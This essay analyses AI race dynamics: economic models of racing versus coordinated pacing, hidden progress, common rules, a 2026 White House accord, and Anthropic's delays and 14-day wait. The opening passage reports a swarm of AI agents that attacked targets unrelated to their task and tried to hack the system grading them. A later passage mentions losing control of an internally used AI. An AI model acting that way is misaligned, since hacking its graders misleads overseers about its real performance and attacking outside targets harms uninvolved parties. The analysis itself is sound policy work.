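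Customers press the developer of a niche product to make it reliable, but an automated researcher that is never sold has no customers. Its developer wants its own experiments to work, so it will fix faults that visibly waste computing power, but it has less reason to look for faults that make results look better than they are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. An automated researcher that fooled its graders this way could seem to be doing well.

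Staff can partly take the place of customers, because they see the systems that a company doesn't sell. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is his account of his own company. He also thinks the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, which gives even a careful developer a reason to stay ahead. He acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

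### When rivals can slow down together

The laboratories in Gan's model can't offer to slow down if their rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety improves at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within the level that safety allows. Beyond that level, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

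A firm's profits per year are

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

so α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger, which means that both firms get richer if they advance together.

The comparison is between two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a leader that is not too far beyond the safe level waits for safety and its rival to catch up, and then both firms advance only as fast as safety does.

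Whether pacing can last depends on the hazard, λ, which is the yearly rate at which disasters happen beyond the safe level. It is simplest to treat λ as constant. If two level firms pace, their profits grow more slowly than in a race, by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. In return they avoid the hazard. Both are therefore better off pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

When this holds, neither firm gains by breaking away, because the other would respond by racing.

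But if the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down loses more growth, (1 − g)α a year, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. Racing is therefore stable as long as λ is at most (1 − g)α. Between the two limits, the same two firms could either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

For example, suppose safety improves at half of full speed and α is 0.4, so that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about half.

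| Harm from a rival's progress (β) | Hazard below which pacing cannot last | Hazard above which racing is not stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Restraint becomes possible at a lower hazard when rivals do each other more harm. Suppose each firm now earns 10 billion dollars a year, discounts future profits at 35 per cent a year, and faces a hazard of 0.1, or about a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year beyond the safe level. If β is 0.3, pacing is worth 33 billion to each firm and racing 29 billion. If β is 0.1, pacing is worth 50 billion and racing 67 billion, because a rival's progress does so little harm that both firms' gains from racing outweigh the danger.

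Niches do not necessarily calm a race. In Gan's model, secure niches make firms more patient because progress only makes fixed sums arrive sooner. In Fudenberg and Koh's, progress makes firms richer every year, and firms that hardly compete keep more of the gain. Niches could therefore make developers less willing to slow down if new capabilities mainly create new business. In a race for one decisive capability, each firm's progress comes largely at the other's expense, so the two firms have less to lose from a joint slowdown. They may still not agree to one, since racing is stable at a hazard of 0.1 in every row of the table.

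Faster safety research helps firms to slow down. If safety improved at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, racing would stop being stable once the hazard exceeded 0.08. But pacing may come too late. If AI is already far beyond the safe level, waiting for safety to catch up means long exposure to danger and a lot of lost growth, so the leader prefers to keep racing.

The firms in this model care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the damage to everyone else. But firms respond to the danger they believe in, so two chief executives who both thought the hazard was 0.02 would race even if it was really 0.2.

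### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

A firm will slow down for its rival only if it can see whether the rival is slowing down too. Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming a firm keeps each new model hidden for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm can then race in secret for that long. When its rival finds out, the rival races too, but the first firm keeps the lead it built.

In the example with β at 0.3 and a hazard of 0.1, pacing can last only if models stay hidden for no more than about 15 months. At a hazard of 0.07, the limit is five and a half months. At a hazard above 0.2, pacing can last however long models stay hidden, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing.

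For automated research, these limits are probably too generous. In the model, a hidden lead stays the same size before and after the rival responds, but an automated researcher might make it grow. A developer might also never release its best research system. In the model, hidden systems are also harmless until they are released, but a company can lose control of an AI it uses only internally.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators, such as METR, access to internal models as a remedy. These evaluators do not have to reveal how a model works, but a rival could learn even from METR's redacted assessment that Anthropic was speeding up.

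In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness can make a very decisive race more dangerous, but a firm that learns it is level with its rival can respond only by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm can also slow down and see whether its rival does the same. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help if developers have some arrangement for slowing down in place before they learn how close they are.

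### One target for common rules

One advantage of a decisive capability is that anyone who wants to make the race safer knows where to look. Regulators would need rules for hundreds of AI products if each were dangerous in its own way, but if most of the danger came from automated research at a few developers, they could concentrate on the models and computing power used for that research.

Self-improvement has no clear boundary, though. Amodei's November essay, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, 2026), describes it as a broad spectrum. This runs from using AI to make chips do calculations more efficiently, which companies have done for years, to AI models building their successors with no human involvement. A rule has to draw a line somewhere between these, and the same data centres can serve customers one day and run research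 the next.

In Gan's model, the effect of a rule depends heavily on whether it covers all developers. In the table, "research" and "safety" mean the shares of a laboratory's computing power used for each.

| Policy | Research by each laboratory | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One laboratory cuts research to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All must spend 10% on safety | 59% | 68% |
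| All must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common limit on research, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit on research, no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |
| All publish their capability findings at once | 0.06% on average | 6% |

If one of the three laboratories almost stops its research, the risk falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction from holding all three to the same limit. Its rivals slow down a little because they are more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe.

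How other laboratories respond when one slows down depends on how the market divides its rewards. If one of three laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times each laboratory's secure business. If the prize is worth less, they speed up, because their odds of winning rise above one in three. This makes each further month of speed slightly more valuable to them, which outweighs the extra they stand to lose. One developer's restraint may therefore work somewhat better in a race for a decisive capability than in a market with large niches, although it doesn't work very well in either.

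Raising the compulsory share of safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns. The laboratories then go faster by taking computing power from customers. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive at no extra cost, the laboratories speed up in the same way and cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit.

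Publishing every capability finding removes the reason to race. No laboratory can get ahead, because the others have each result as soon as it does, and a laboratory that speeds up its research moves all of them closer to danger. This works only if laboratories publish everything immediately, since delaying or withholding results would let them compete for a lead again. Gan does not mention that published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

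The hardest part of a common limit would be enforcing it. If the three laboratories agreed to the pace that is best for them as a group, a laboratory that secretly finished a month early would gain about 2.7 per cent of its stake. If timing didn't affect the prize, it would gain less than 0.2 per cent. A decisive capability therefore gives developers far more reason to cheat, although it also gives inspectors fewer places to search.

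Rivals that agree to limit their research could also break competition law. Amodei accepts in his September essay that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Gan argues that the authorities should distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that exempting the first kind would be harmless.

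### What the companies agreed to in 2026

Staff at the companies describe the same obstacle that appears in the models. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development, 1,386 of them wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic called in June for the option of a coordinated slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. The call came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and it gave few details of how companies would prove they had slowed down.

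In September, Amodei made a more specific proposal. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, the one step it could take without its rivals. Amodei argued for acting then because AI was speeding up its own development and the attacks by the swarm of agents had shown what could go wrong. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced their support. This fits their finding that firms are more willing to pace when they think the danger is high, but firms give up nothing by publicly supporting a slowdown until someone has to slow down.

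The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, is much less demanding. "Super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

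In Gan's model, the accord can lower risk only through safety work, as in the rows of the table where laboratories must spend more on safety. Every laboratory would still gain as much as before by speeding up. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audits. An auditor who reports only to a company's board might catch a dangerous model, but wouldn't help rivals see whether the company was holding back. However, the accord gets six competitors to meet regularly and set common standards, and its text allows the controls to be turned into law later. Gan's model can't show how well the audits would work.

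### How much time Anthropic's delays buy

Anthropic went further in November and slowed some of its own work, postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei writes in his essay that the delay was meant to improve alignment and protect the model better against theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models' capabilities to work such as alignment.

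The new waiting period is aimed more directly at self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) allows Anthropic to use the new model for safety research during those two weeks, which could give safety work a short head start. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless.

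Lifland estimates how much these measures would slow AI down. His figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures assume that companies keep waiting throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, they also assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model. The six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the delay is slightly longer.

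Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The waits cause so little delay because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results are similar to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, since Gould and Bostock also use the AI Futures Project's model.

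We can use Gan's parameters to roughly estimate what a developer would lose by taking these measures if its rivals didn't follow. It would lose between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of its stake with a delay of two or three days at the finish, and about 2.5 per cent if it kept up a 14-day wait, with a delay of four weeks. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

The same calculation may explain why Amodei asks for more from the law than from his own company. He proposes a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If one developer did this alone and finished three and a half to five months late, it would lose between 9 and 13 per cent of its stake. If all developers had to wait, each would lose only about 1 per cent. Under the model, we would expect his conduct from a developer that wants a slower race but won't risk losing it, though we would also expect it from a company that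 wanted to look careful without giving up much.

Amodei judges the length of the delay partly by how close his rivals are. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This comparison measures how much ground Anthropic might lose by waiting, but it doesn't show whether six weeks is long enough to make the next model safe. Amodei also opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

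Lifland thinks the time needed is many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match, while Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap slows research before anyone agrees on how dangerous a model is. A capability threshold restricts nothing until a model reaches it, and whether to block the model then depends on safety assessments that Lifland considers too unreliable to settle disputes.

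Moving 100 people to alignment and similar work is clearer evidence of safety investment than any of the delays, because it directly adds to that work. It is hard to judge how large the shift is without knowing how many people remain on capabilities, or whether the company will replace those who moved. Anthropic also made these choices while it was among the leaders. We would learn more by seeing whether it kept to the 14-day wait after a rival overtook it.
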